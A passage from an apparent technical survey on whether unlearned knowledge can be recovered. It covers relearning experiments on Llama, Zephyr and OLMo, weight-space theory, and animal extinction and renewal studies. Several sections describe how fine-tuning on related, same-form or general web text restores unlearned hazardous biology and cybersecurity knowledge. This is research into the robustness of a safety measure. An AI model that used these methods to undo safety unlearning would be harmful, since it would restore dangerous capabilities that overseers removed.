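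Harvey and Stone tested the idea on a network like Hinton and Plaut's, with the same numbers of units and 100 pairs to learn. They damaged its memory by teaching it five new pairs, then taught it another five. After one pass through the second five, performance on the original 100 had improved in 241 of 380 runs, or 63 percent. After five passes, it was better in fewer than half of the runs. When they damaged the weights with random noise instead, 65 percent of runs improved at first, and more than half were still better after 50 passes.

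These figures show how many runs improved but not by how much, and all 380 runs used the same original list. Hinton also suggested to the researchers an explanation that doesn't involve memory. New training might make the network's outputs less extreme, which can reduce the average squared error on any list. A network that had never learned the original pairs would have tested this, but the experiment did not include one.

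The classic work therefore predicts that training on unrelated material will often restore a little unlearned knowledge for a short time. It also predicts that new material will help less than old material, or at least no more, as Stone and Jupp proved for their linear network.

### Background text without the answers

Language models can recover far more than this from text only loosely related to what they lost. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, trained Llama 2 7B to memorise eight paragraphs of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* and then made it unlearn them. Next they trained it on general descriptions of Harry, Ron and Hermione written by GPT-4, which contained none of the novel's text. They tested the model on 15 passages of 80 words, giving it the first half of each and comparing its continuation with the book. They scored the match with ROUGE-L,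 which measures, from 0 to 1, how many words two texts share in the same order.

The descriptions raised the scores well above those of the unlearned model, especially after gradient ascent and NPO. In one case the model finished a sentence about owls bringing letters exactly as the novel does. In another it gave the wrong continuation but included memorised text from elsewhere in the excerpt. The descriptions contained neither piece of text.

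As a control, Hu and colleagues trained an ordinary copy of Llama 2, without the extra memorisation, on the same descriptions. Its score was 0.145 before this training and 0.141 after, so training on the descriptions does not teach a model the novel's wording. The control is imperfect because Llama 2 had probably been trained on some of the book already, but that earlier exposure should have made recovery easier.

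They found the same with TOFU's fictional authors. After 30 steps of training on questions and answers that mentioned one book by each author, an unlearned model could name other books by them 40 percent of the time. By 60 steps, this had fallen to 20 percent. A model that had never learned about the authors could never name their other books. One author in TOFU wrote *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. After 30 steps on material that mentioned only the first title, the model recalled the second. After 48 steps, it gave a nonexistent title, *Promise by the River Algiers*, which is a variation on the first. As in Harvey and Stone's experiment, the new material first helped the old memory and then began to replace it.

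To find out why this happens, Hu and colleagues taught a model lists of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", and then had it unlearn the lists. They retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". This also made "Mark" more probable, although it never appeared in the retraining. Gradient ascent makes every name on a list improbable but does not necessarily break the link from one name to the next, so once "Anthony" is probable again, "Mark" can follow. The stronger the original link, the more often the pair came back. After the longest retraining, it came back in all 100 tests when it had appeared seven times in each original list, in 23 when it had appeared three times, and in none when it had appeared once.

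The choice of retraining text also mattered a great deal:

| Retraining text | Tests in which "Mark" returned |
|---|---|
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| English female names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| No retraining | 0% |

Even gibberish had some effect, which fits Harvey and Stone's argument, but related text had a much larger one.

### Topic and sentence form

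Texts on the same topic often share phrasing, so it is not obvious which similarity restores unlearned knowledge. Results from an earlier benchmark, BLUR, suggested that it was topic. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) noticed that BLUR's retraining texts differed in length, so models had trained for more steps on some than on others. When they used the same number of steps for every text and recorded the best score reached during training, most of the advantage of closely related text disappeared. On BLUR's Harry Potter questions, even "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as passages about Harry Potter. However, taking the best score favors runs whose scores fluctuate. The scores also measured overlap with the original model's answers, so part of the gain may have been regained fluency rather than knowledge.

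They then separated topic from form in TOFU. Llama 2 7B unlearned ten fictional authors, and the test asked for their full names. One question, for example, gives a birthplace and date, and the answer is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Yoon and colleagues compared two retraining sets:

- The same-topic set asks other things about the same ten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born.
- The same-form set asks for the full names of different authors, whom the model had not unlearned.

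They measured similarity of form by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits / length of the longer sentence)

The same-form set scored 0.45 against the test questions and the same-topic set 0.23.

They unlearned the authors with gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. SCRUB pushes the model's output probabilities away from the original model's on the forget set while keeping them close on the retain set. With all three methods, the same-form set restored more names than the same-topic set. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-form set restored names within a few steps, while the same-topic set restored none, however long the retraining. SCRUB hid the names sooner than the other two methods, but the same-form set brought all of them back. In one comparison, same-form retraining recovered 20 percent of the names after 11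 steps and 80 percent after 23, while same-topic retraining had recovered none after 47.

A model trained without the ten authors gave none of their names after training on either set, so training on other authors' names doesn't teach these. The same-topic set's failure is more surprising because that set contains the names. Anyone who reads that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City could use this to answer the test question, but neither model did.

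The answers to the questions about full names begin with similar words, such as "The author's full name is". Unlearning lowered the probability of these shared words more than that of the names. Yoon and colleagues showed this by giving the unlearned model the opening words of the answer, after which it produced the correct name about 90 percent of the time without retraining. Training on the same-form set therefore only had to make the opening words probable again.

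Retraining does teach the model the format of the answers, and for these authors that is how the names come back. But the names must already have been in the weights, because the never-taught model learned the format from the same questions and still could not produce them.

Hinton and Plaut's theory predicts this result. All the inputs to their network shared a pattern, which aligned the gradients of different input-output pairs, and the repeated phrases seem to have the same effect. Yoon and colleagues found that, in the unlearned models, the gradients of the same-form set were much closer to those of the forgotten questions.

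### Paraphrasing the forget set

If unlearning mostly suppresses a repeated phrase, varying the phrase should make it suppress the names. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the forgotten questions in many ways, which lowered their similarity to the same-form set from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the rewritten questions, the same-form set no longer restored any names. Supplying the opening words of the answer still produced 30 percent of the names after 25 steps, but none later.

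The model also needed fewer steps to forget, so the rest of its knowledge degraded less. It scored 0.31 instead of 0.16 on a combined measure for the retain set, which runs from 0 to 1. Paraphrases by Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model than GPT-4o, protected the names nearly as well.

However, the retraining set in these tests kept the original wording, which the paraphrases were meant to avoid. A fairer test would also vary the wording of the retraining questions. The names might then return, although the failure of the supplied openings suggests that the paraphrases suppressed more than a single phrase.

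### How far the result extends beyond TOFU

TOFU's questions about full names are unusually uniform, so this test may exaggerate how much form matters. Yoon and colleagues therefore ran a similar test on ten Harry Potter trivia questions whose answers Llama 2 had learned in pretraining. Training on passages about Harry Potter restored little of the unlearned knowledge, even though the passages contained answers to five of the questions. Training on trivia about other fictional worlds, such as the date of Frodo Baggins's birthday, restored a lot, and the answers sometimes scored higher than before unlearning.

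Those higher scores call for caution because another language model graded the answers, and practice with trivia probably helps Llama 2 write answers that get good grades. Unlike Deeb and Roger, Yoon and colleagues did not give the original model the same practice before comparing scores.

A further experiment checked whether knowledge returned because the training material resembled the test. A model unlearned scientific articles, including a review of enzymes that help control blood pressure, and then answered five questions about the review. Training on nonsense sentences built like those in the review restored more knowledge than training on nonsense questions built like those in the test, so resemblance to the test can't explain the recovery. But the nonsense sentences kept some of the review's terms, including the abbreviated name of the main enzyme, so they shared some of its topic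 as well as its form.

Hu and colleagues have evidence that topic can matter even when the wording is completely different. They trained an unlearned model on general background about the subjects of the WMDP questions, without direct answers. Its accuracy rose from 24.7 percent, about what guessing would give, to 47.8 percent. The German version of the experiment still reached 43.8 percent, although German shares few phrases with the English forget set. Training on gibberish left the model at 25.1 percent. These figures probably overstate the recovery, because background knowledge can help rule out wrong choices, and the experiment didn't include a model that had never been taught the material to show how much it helps.

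When the forgotten answers repeat the same few phrases, the form of the training material clearly predicts recovery better than its topic does. For ordinary prose, the evidence is mixed. Gradient similarity may predict recovery better than either, because it depends on how the particular model stores and suppresses the material.

### General web text

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, did not choose related text at all. They made Zephyr 7B and Llama 3 8B unlearn biology from Wikipedia articles, using RMU and LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent. They then trained the models on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. The percentages of multiple-choice biology questions that the models answered correctly were as follows:

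| Model and method | Original | After unlearning | After training on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 64.6 | 7.4 | 64.7 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 64.6 | 9.7 | 59.9 |
| Llama, LLMU | 69.6 | 11.7 | 71.3 |
| Llama, RMU | 69.6 | 13.6 | 69.5 |

The training lasted 1,000 steps, but in most cases 100 were enough for a full recovery.

The unlearned models scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four choices because they left most questions unanswered. Judging from their accuracy on the questions they did answer, they seem to have answered only about 16 to 40 percent of all the questions. Some of the recovery is therefore just the renewed ability to pick a letter, but a model that had regained only that ability would score about 25 percent, and the recovered models scored 60 to 71 percent.

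The web text is unlikely to have taught the models enough biology in 100 steps to match their original scores across ten subjects, from anatomy to virology, since most of the pages were unrelated. But this can't be ruled out, because a general collection of web pages contains some biology, and Doshi and Stickland report no comparison with a model that was never taught the subject. LLMU had also badly damaged the models, raising Zephyr's perplexity on ordinary web text from 8 to about 2 billion. Repairing such general damage would restore biology along with everything else, which is how Sondej and Yang explained much of the recovery in earlier tests.

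### Training only on the retain set

Image classifiers allow a stricter test, because they are small enough to retrain from scratch and it is clear which pictures they have seen. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) used a network with about 11 million weights that sorts small photographs into ten classes. After the network had trained on 50,000 photographs, the researchers made it unlearn 500 atypical pictures of airplanes. They chose atypical pictures because a network can recognise an ordinary airplane without having seen that picture. Even a network retrained from scratch without the ordinary pictures almost always classified them correctly, so there was no forgetting to measure.

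The retrained network correctly identified slightly less than half of the atypical airplanes. Several unlearning methods lowered the original network's accuracy to about the same level. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained all the networks further on the retain set alone, which contained none of the 500 pictures. The retrained network's accuracy stayed the same, but the accuracy of networks unlearned with SCRUB, random labels or a method that alters internal activations rose to nearly 100 percent.

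The retraining could not have taught the networks these pictures, and the retrained network had the same practice with the format. It could still have learned from other airplanes how to classify odd ones, but its accuracy did not change. The result was even clearer when the 500 atypical pictures came from all ten classes. The retrained network's accuracy stayed very low, while many of the unlearned networks again reached nearly 100 percent.

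Siddiqui and colleagues also replaced the retain set with photographs of the same kind that the network had never seen. Training on these restored somewhat less of the unlearned knowledge than training on the retain set, as one would expect from Stone and Jupp's theorem. The new photographs could still produce much of the recovery.

### Distance from the original weights

Methods differed widely in how well they resisted this retraining. The best predictor was how far a method had moved the weights, which Siddiqui and colleagues measured as the straight-line distance between the original and unlearned networks. The methods that failed had barely moved the weights. Those that moved them further generally resisted better, including two that train on the retain set while shrinking weights that aren't needed for it.

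The researchers then designed methods to increase the distance. The simplest adds random noise to every weight, then repairs the network by training it on the retain set. After a single pass of repair, accuracy on the forgotten pictures was 43.5 percent, and further training on the retain set raised it only to 61.1 percent. After the same single pass, a network unlearned by shrinking its weights still scored 99.99 percent on those pictures, and it needed about 100 passes to reach similar resistance. The methods that best resisted recovery were also less accurate on new photographs.

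This differs from the classic geometric accounts, which start from a single solution that retraining can move the weights back towards. In Hinton and Plaut's small network, recovery did not depend on how far forgetting had pushed the weights, and in Harvey and Stone's argument a longer push makes some initial improvement more likely. A large network, however, has many sets of weights that classify the retain set well. If unlearning leaves the weights close to the original solution, training on the retain set probably returns them to it, which also restores the forgotten pictures. If unlearning moves the weights further away, training can settle on another solution that never included those pictures.

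Distance from the original weights is still only a rough guide to whether forgotten knowledge can be restored. When the researchers applied the same settings to a network about twice the size, maximising distance no longer kept the forgotten pictures from being recovered. A large distance also doesn't prove that knowledge is gone. Stone and Jupp's network lost nothing when every weight was shrunk by a fifth, even though this moved it a long way from its original weights.

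## Why large models recover more than the linear theory allows

Stone and Jupp's formula for the recovery of unshown items, n₂/n, gives figures far too low for language models. Deeb and Roger retrained Llama 3 8B on 628 forgotten facts, so n₂ is 628. In the theorem, n is the number of weights leading to one output unit, and the nearest equivalent in Llama 3 8B is the 4,096 inputs that a unit typically receives. The expected recovery is then

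n₂ / n = 628 / 4,096 = 0.15

If n instead counts all 8 billion weights, the expected recovery is less than one part in ten million. But about 80 percent of the above-chance accuracy returned on the facts left out of retraining.

This comparison is only a guide, because the formula gives a share of squared error and the experiment measured accuracy. A model answers a question correctly when the right answer scores higher than every wrong choice. If forgetting has left the right answer's score just below the highest wrong one, a small repair is enough, and accuracy recovers much faster than the squared error falls. If the score is far below, even a large repair may not make the answer correct. Near misses could explain part of the gap, but they would have to be very common to explain all of it.

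The error more likely comes from the formula's assumption about damage. Stone and Jupp assume that forgetting damages the weights equally in all n directions, so relearning 628 facts repairs the damage in only 628 of those directions. For the formula to give 0.8, the damage would have to lie in only 628 / 0.8 = 785 directions. That could happen if forgetting changed many facts in the same way, and recent work on fine-tuning shows how this can happen.

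### Old facts that disappear and return

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on invented biographies of 4,000 people, with six facts about each, such as birthplace and employer. For each kind of fact, they randomly split the possible answers into two halves, using one half only for people in group A and the other only for people in group B. If Boston is in group A's half, for example, nobody in group B was born there.

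Once the model knew all these facts, the researchers trained it on 500 new people and never showed it the old ones again. When the new people's answers came from both halves, accuracy on groups A and B declined slowly and steadily. When the new answers came only from the second half, the model at first retained most of group B's facts, but accuracy on group A fell to 12 percent within about 50 steps. Accuracy on group A then partly recovered as training on the new people continued, but later declined permanently.

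The new biographies contained nothing about group A, so the facts that returned must have survived the collapse. Even at the lowest point, the model ranked the correct answer above every other answer from the first half for 86 percent of group A's facts. For someone born in Boston, it typically still ranked Boston above the other cities in the first half, but it ranked cities outside that half, such as Oslo, above all of them.

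### How one shift hides many facts

Palit and colleagues explain the collapse with a simple associative memory. Each fact has a key, a list of numbers that represents the question, and a value, which is the answer. The key of fact i is

kᵢ = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · eᵢ

Here μ is a pattern that all the keys share, eᵢ is a random pattern specific to fact i, and both have length 1. The strength of the shared pattern is α, which is between 0 and 1. In a language model, part of the shared pattern would come from wording, since questions about different people's birthplaces look alike.

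The network turns each key into a hidden state and reads the answer from that state. When it trains on a new fact b, it changes its weights to correct b's hidden state. The same change moves the hidden state of an old fact a, in proportion to how much the two keys overlap:

movement of a's state = −(overlap of a's and b's keys) × (error on b)

Random patterns with many entries are almost at right angles to each other, so any two keys overlap by about α. Averaging over all the new facts gives

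movement of every old state ≈ −α × (average error on the new facts)

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old states move together. This common shift leaves the differences between old facts mostly intact, but it can change which half of the answers the network favors.

This requires the errors on the new facts to have something in common. At first the network spreads its guesses over both halves of the possible answers, although all the new answers are in the second half. Every error therefore pushes its guesses towards the second half, which overrides group A's answers. When the new answers come from both halves, the old states still move nearly as far, but the push towards one half is ten times weaker.

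The network also learns what the new facts have in common much sooner than it learns the individual facts. The common part of the errors moves every state with weight α, while a single fact's error corrects its own state with weight 1 divided by the number of new facts. In the simulations, α was 0.5 and there were 128 new facts, so the common part had 64 times the weight.

Hinton and Plaut's inputs fit this description. The inputs share a constant pattern that makes up half of each input's squared length, so α is 0.5, and their transfer of 0.25 is α². Hinton and Plaut's calculation assumed random damage to the weights, which affects the shared part only by chance. Training on new facts with similar answers moves the weights along the shared part at every step, so the common error can be much larger.

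### How normalization withdraws the shift

Language models normalize their hidden states at many points, rescaling them to a standard length. As a result, a growing common shift shrinks the part of each state that identifies the fact. Suppose that part has length 3 and initially makes up the whole state. Adding a shift of length 4 at right angles to it gives a state of length √(3² + 4²) = 5. After rescaling, that part is 3/5 of its former size.

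Early in training, this shrinkage helps the network with the new facts, because their individual parts still point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the new facts, their individual parts point to the right answers, and the shift gets in the way. Gradient descent then reduces the shift, and because old and new facts share it, the old answers return as well. For a shift of length s, Palit and colleagues derive approximately

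change in s ∝ σ × (shared margin) − s × (individual margin)

where σ is the length of the individual parts. Each margin measures how much that part of the state favors the right answer over the network's current prediction, averaged over the new facts. The shared margin soon falls to about zero, because the shift can favor one half of the answers but cannot pick the right one within it. The individual margin starts negative, which makes the shift grow, and later turns positive, which makes it shrink. Without normalization, the term with the individual margin disappears and nothing reverses the shift. In simulations without normalization, the old facts never recovered.

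In the simulations with normalization, accuracy on group A fell to 17 percent. Removing only the part of the weight change that acted on the shared pattern raised it to 100 percent. After about 1,000 steps, the same removal raised accuracy from 55 to 91 percent. The remaining loss comes from changes specific to each fact, which accumulate and are never reversed. When the network got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer to a randomly chosen new fact.

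Palit and colleagues also repeated a version of Hinton and Plaut's partial retraining. They mixed 16 of group A's 128 facts into the training on new facts and tested the other 112. These reminders raised the lowest accuracy on the 112 from 17 to 50 percent, preventing about 40 percent of the loss. With 128 inputs per unit, the linear theory's n₂/n predicts 16/128, or 12.5 percent. The comparison is inexact because the reminders came during forgetting rather than after it, and the test again measured accuracy rather than squared error. Still, the effect was larger than predicted, as it was in Llama. The reminders barely affected the slow decline, raising final accuracy only from 54 to 62 percent.

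### Tests in trained models

This explanation can be checked in the biography model. The researchers measured how much each possible answer's score had changed since the start of fine-tuning, averaged the change over group A's facts of the same kind, and subtracted that average. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. This model lacked the feed-forward layers of ordinary language models. In a version with those layers, accuracy on group A fell to 53 percent, and subtracting the average raised it to 99 percent.

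The timing of the reversal also fits. Changing the learning rate and the number of examples per step moved the first model's lowest point from step 34 to step 100, but the model always knew between 36 and 44 percent of the new facts at that point. The reversal therefore depends on how well the model has learned the new facts. When there were fewer new facts, it came after the model had learned a larger share of them.

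Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, on 422 facts from its pretraining. They trained it on one of two kinds of new facts. One kind assigned random employers, cities and languages to invented people. The other matched real products with their manufacturers, which are partly predictable from the product, since a car probably comes from a carmaker. Accuracy on the old facts fell in both cases, but it recovered by itself only with the invented people. With the products, the shift kept helping the model choose among manufacturers, so training never removed it.

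To test whether a common shift hid the old facts, the researchers edited the model's weight matrices, which are tables of weights that each turn one list of numbers into another. Any change to such a table is a sum of simple patterns, each of which responds to one direction in the input and pushes the output in one direction. They removed the largest of these patterns from the change that fine-tuning had made to each table. As a control, they removed a random pattern of the same size. Accuracy on the old facts had been 87 percent before fine-tuning, and afterwards it was as follows:

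| New facts | Training step | No edit | Largest pattern removed | Random pattern removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 28 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 38 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 73 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 55 |

At step 80 with the invented people, the edit restored 49 of the 59 points lost, or 83 percent, although the pattern typically accounted for only about 15 percent of the squared size of the change. The edit also removed some of the new knowledge, but it seems to have done more than return the model to an earlier stage of training. At 34 percent accuracy on the product facts, the edited model still had 88 percent accuracy on the old facts, compared with 73 percent for the unedited model when it had learned as many product facts.

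A smaller effect was unrelated to the shift. In the first 25 to 30 steps, accuracy on the old facts rose from 87 to about 93 percent. For every newly correct fact, the model had already ranked the right answer above the other possible answers, but had continued the sentence with something that wasn't an answer. Any training on short factual statements can produce this kind of improvement, so Deeb and Roger control for it by giving the original model the same retraining.

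A common shift would account for much of the gap in Llama. Suppose that a share q of the squared error comes from the common shift and retraining removes all of it, while the rest of the error follows Stone and Jupp's formula. Then

recovery = q + (1 − q) × n₂/n

A recovery of 0.8 requires q to be about 0.76 if n₂/n is 0.15, and 0.8 if n₂/n is close to zero, so the uncertainty about n hardly matters if most of the damage is common. This calculation is rough because it still treats accuracy as squared error, and q is inferred from the recovery it is supposed to explain. OLMo 2 1B is also the only pretrained model in which Palit and colleagues tested the edit.

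### Fast suppression and slow decay

A common shift explains why hidden facts can return together, but not how long they remain recoverable. In Luo and colleagues' grammar experiments, the model suppressed the dropped rules in time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and lost its internal representations of them in time proportional to 1/η². A low learning rate therefore leaves a much longer period in which the knowledge is hidden but intact.

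To check whether the deeper loss was only further suppression, the researchers changed the loss function so that training stopped pushing down tokens that were already very improbable. The suppression then levelled off, but the representations decayed at the same rate as before. This supports their view that noise in training causes the decay.

Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, can speed up the loss of representations. Each step multiplies a weight by 1 − ηλ, where λ sets the strength of the decay, so a weight that training does not replenish shrinks to about 37 percent of its size in 1/(ηλ) steps. With η at 0.0001 and λ at 0.1, this takes 100,000 steps. In the grammar experiments, the representations disappeared after roughly 1/(ηλ) steps whenever that was sooner than noise alone would have destroyed them. Pulling the weights back towards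 their original values delayed the loss or, when the pull was strong enough, prevented it throughout the run. The network still stopped producing the dropped rules as quickly as it did without the pull.

A single multiplication would fully restore Stone and Jupp's shrunken network, but probably not the network that Luo and colleagues trained with weight decay. They kept training their network while its weights shrank, which probably rebuilt the weights that the remaining rules needed and let the others fade.

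After the longest fine-tuning, relearning was slower than first learning at three of the four levels, so savings were negative. The representations had decayed by then, but relearning had started to slow much earlier, when a simple classifier could still identify the dropped rules from the network's internal states almost perfectly. Fine-tuning was making those rules less and less probable, and relearning had to undo this first. Slow relearning can therefore reflect deep suppression as well as erasure.

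The French experiment included a better comparison, a model that had only ever learned English. After 1,000 or more steps of English alone, the bilingual model relearned French almost as slowly as the English-only model learned it. Weight decay was too slow to explain this, since its time constant, 1/(ηλ), was about 170,000 steps, and models trained without weight decay forgot French in a similar way.

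Palit et al. and Luo et al. both find a fast loss that is largely reversible and a slow loss that is not. One group attributes the slow loss to interference from similar new facts, the other to accumulated noise. Both may be right about their own experiments, because the grammar experiments dropped old rules without introducing new ones that could interfere.

### Does deliberate unlearning work the same way?

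Both studies concern ordinary fine-tuning, where forgetting is a side effect. Gradient ascent and RMU compute their changes from the forget set, so they could in principle damage each fact separately. Xiao and colleagues examined what these methods change in practice.

When Llama 3.1 8B processed the forget set, its internal states varied mostly along a few directions, the dominant principal components. Gradient ascent changed the states mainly along these directions. Retraining often reversed more than 90 percent of the change in the dominant directions, but it reversed much less of the change in the minor ones. Other unlearning methods gave the same pattern.

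Xiao and colleagues derive this pattern from a linear approximation of training. For a direction in which the states have variance σ², the share of the change that T steps of retraining reverse is about

1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

where c is a constant. Suppose that one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time retraining has reversed 90 percent of the change in the larger direction, it has reversed only about 2 percent in the smaller one. Stone and Jupp's formula leaves out such differences because it assumes that inputs and damage have no preferred direction.

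In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) compared the directions of the weight changes. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on hazardous biology text for 50 steps, as someone trying to restore the knowledge might, and measured how much of the change lay in the top 50 directions of the model's activity on that text. The share was about 34 percent. For four standard unlearning methods it was between 33 and 41 percent, and for their own method, which avoids those directions, it was about 6 percent. The top directions corresponded to very common words and broad terms such as "virus", and the lower ones to specific laboratory techniques and virus strains. Standard unlearning therefore seems to act largely on what biology texts have in common.

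This overlap shows only that retraining could undo unlearning, because two changes can lie in the same 50 directions without being opposites. The evidence that it does comes from Xiao and colleagues' measurements of reversal. They also tested the role of the dominant directions by excluding them from the unlearning loss. Accuracy after retraining was then 6.0 points lower on the cybersecurity questions and 3.3 points lower on the biology questions than when they excluded the same number of random directions. The differences are modest because the underlying method already avoided much of the shared activity.

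These dominant directions are not quite a common shift, since different facts can move different distances along them, or in opposite directions. The closest counterpart to the shared part of Palit and colleagues' keys is the average internal state. Xiao and colleagues excluded this average as well. Leaving it in raised accuracy after retraining by 9 points for biology but made no difference for cybersecurity.

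RMU's effect resembles a common shift by design, because the method pushes the model's states on all forget texts towards one random target. If the target is large compared with the original states, the states all move in nearly the same direction, so it is unsurprising that retraining on some of the facts brings back others.

The explanation therefore applies in part to standard unlearning, which concentrates its changes in shared directions, where retraining reverses them. The spontaneous recovery that Palit and colleagues observed is less likely to occur, because it depends on new facts that the shift starts to obstruct, and unlearning alone introduces none. A more direct test would be to remove the largest pattern from the weight changes made by gradient ascent or RMU and check whether the forgotten facts return.

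Unlearning for longer does not necessarily make a model more resistant to retraining. In early experiments with their method, Sondej and colleagues found that making more than one or two passes through the forget set suppressed the knowledge more strongly but left the model less resistant to retraining. Those runs were probably much too short to reach the slow decay reported by Luo and colleagues, which took orders of magnitude more steps than suppression did in the grammar experiments.

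### Model size and repeated facts

If recovery depended only on n₂/n, larger models would recover a smaller share of their knowledge from the same number of retraining facts. A common shift implies no such decline, because correcting one shared direction helps every fact that depends on it, however many weights the model has.

Measurements of output alone show little effect of size after unlearning. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) fine-tuned models of up to 7 billion weights on the same material and then trained them to unlearn it. Before unlearning, the score for exact reproduction grew with the number of weights to the power 0.269, so a model ten times larger scored about 1.9 times as high. The power was only 0.111 for paraphrased questions, so a model ten times larger scored about 1.3 times as high. After unlearning, the scores fell to a similar range at every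 size.

Relearning comes closer to measuring what a model retains after unlearning. In Chen and colleagues' TOFU experiment, the larger Llama model regained slightly more than the smaller one with every unlearning method except NPO, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the retraining included the forgotten answers. Luo and colleagues trained coding models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to use only one style of formatting, and looked for their two stages of forgetting. They saw a similar separation between suppression and deeper loss, but only in some cases.

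Larger models do not consistently recover more when the prompt is changed. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) measured how much more unlearned models revealed under a different prompt. For knowledge of Harry Potter, larger models recovered less, and the correlation between size and recovery was −0.92 with one unlearning method and −0.96 with another. For knowledge of politicians, the correlation was +0.87 with one method and −0.12 with the other. The method with the positive correlation had lowered the largest model's score on politicians only from 55.5 to 50.6 percent. The effect of size therefore seems to depend on the subject and on how well the unlearning worked.

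How often a fact appears in training has a clearer effect. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained models with 20 to 210 million weights on 10,000 invented biographies. Some biographies appeared ten times as often as the others, in varied wordings. The researchers then made the models unlearn questions and answers about these people, and tested them on questions and on completing sentences from the biographies.

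Gradient ascent pushed the smallest model's accuracy on the questions below 20 percent for both frequent and rare biographies. On sentence completion, the model kept about 20 percentage points more of its accuracy for the frequent ones. The larger models answered fewer of the unlearned questions but completed more of the biographies. When Krishnan and colleagues instead trained the smallest model to reply "I don't know", sentence completion never fell below 98 percent.

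A question about someone's employer and a sentence from that person's biography have different keys that lead to the same answer. Unlearning the question affects the sentence only as far as their keys overlap, so a fact learned in many wordings may keep routes to the answer that unlearning barely changed. Those routes give retraining more ways to recover the fact, whereas spare weights reduce recovery in Stone and Jupp's theory.

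The experiment can't show how much of the protection came from the wording, because the more frequent biographies were also more varied. It also involved no retraining. The effect of frequency does extend to a larger model, OLMo 7B, whose pretraining data are public. Krishnan and colleagues compared common facts with rare ones of the same kind, such as the capitals of countries. The common facts appeared at least 100 times as often. The model forgot the rare capitals faster and more completely, both when asked to name them and when asked only to judge whether a stated capital was correct.

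## Forgotten material that returns when the context changes

After Krishnan and colleagues' smallest model learned to answer "I don't know" about certain people, it could still complete their biographies. The two tests used the same weights and differed only in the prompt. Experiments on renewal, the return of a response when an animal moves to a different place, suggest why changing the prompt can matter.

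### Fear that returns in another box

In conditioning, an animal learns that a signal, such as a tone, predicts an outcome, such as a shock. In extinction, the experimenter then keeps presenting the signal without the outcome, and the animal gradually stops responding.

James Nelson, Sanjuan and colleagues, in *Experimental Renewal in Human Participants*, describe a classic 1983 experiment by Bouton and King. Rats learned to fear a tone in one box, context A. One group then went through extinction in the same box, a second group in an equally familiar box, context B, and a third group had no extinction. When all the rats then heard the tone in A, those that had gone through extinction there showed very little fear, but those that had gone through it in B were at first as afraid as the rats that had no extinction. Psychologists call this return of fear ABA renewal, after the contexts of learning,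 extinction and test.

An extinguished response can also return after time has passed (spontaneous recovery) or after the animal experiences the outcome again without the signal, such as a few shocks without the tone (reinstatement). The experimenter doesn't pair the signal with the outcome again in any of these cases, so the animal can't simply have relearned the association.

Bouton and Ricker (1994), in *Renewal of extinguished responding in a second context*, asked whether an animal has to go back to the place where it learned. They trained 16 rats to press a lever for food in two boxes that differed in their walls, floor and smell. In box A, the lights went out for a minute on 12 occasions, each ending in a shock. Frightened rats press less, so the measure was

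suppression ratio = presses during the signal / (presses during the signal + presses in the minute before)

A ratio of 0.5 means that the signal had no effect, and 0 means that the rat stopped pressing. The average on the last learning trial was 0.15, which means the rats pressed at about 18 percent of their usual rate. Extinction also took place in A, with 32 periods of darkness and no shocks. By the last period, the ratio was no longer reliably different from 0.5.

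When the lights later went out in B, the rats pressed significantly less than they did when the lights went out in A. Before the signal, they had pressed at similar rates in both boxes (34.6 times a minute in B and 37.6 in A), so they were not simply more afraid of B. Bouton and Ricker found the same effect with food. After training, rats checked the food cup about 10.5 times during a tone. Extinction reduced this to 0.4, and the response returned when the tone sounded in the other box.

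This version of renewal, called AAB, is less dependable than ABA, so leaving the place of extinction does not always bring the response back. Two earlier experiments from Bouton's laboratory failed to produce it. In *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding*, 12 rats even responded less in the new box than in the old one.

### Extinction as a second memory

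Bouton argues that extinction leaves the first association in place and adds a second one that inhibits it. The signal alone activates the first association, but the second also requires the context in which extinction took place. The response is therefore suppressed in that context and returns elsewhere. If the passage of time also counts as a change of context, the same account explains spontaneous recovery.

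Bouton and King's results count against two simpler explanations for the fear's return. The first is that the rats feared box A itself, because they received shocks there, and this fear added to a weak remaining fear of the tone. But during extinction, the rats feared the tone as much in B as in A, so their fear had not depended on being in A. The second is that box B had become a sign of safety. The rats had also learned to fear a light, and the experimenters later extinguished that fear in B. If B had signaled safety, rats that had already gone through extinction there should have lost their fear of the light sooner than the others, but they did not.

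Context may still contribute directly in some experiments. According to *SSCC TD*, a paper on a computer model of conditioning, associations with the context cannot explain every case of renewal, but they undeniably contribute, particularly when the test takes place where the animal first learned. A return in a third, neutral context (ABC) is therefore better evidence. Nelson and colleagues found such a return in people playing a video game. The players learned to stop shooting when a coloured sensor predicted an attack. After extinction in a second fictional galaxy, they stopped shooting again when the sensor appeared in a third.

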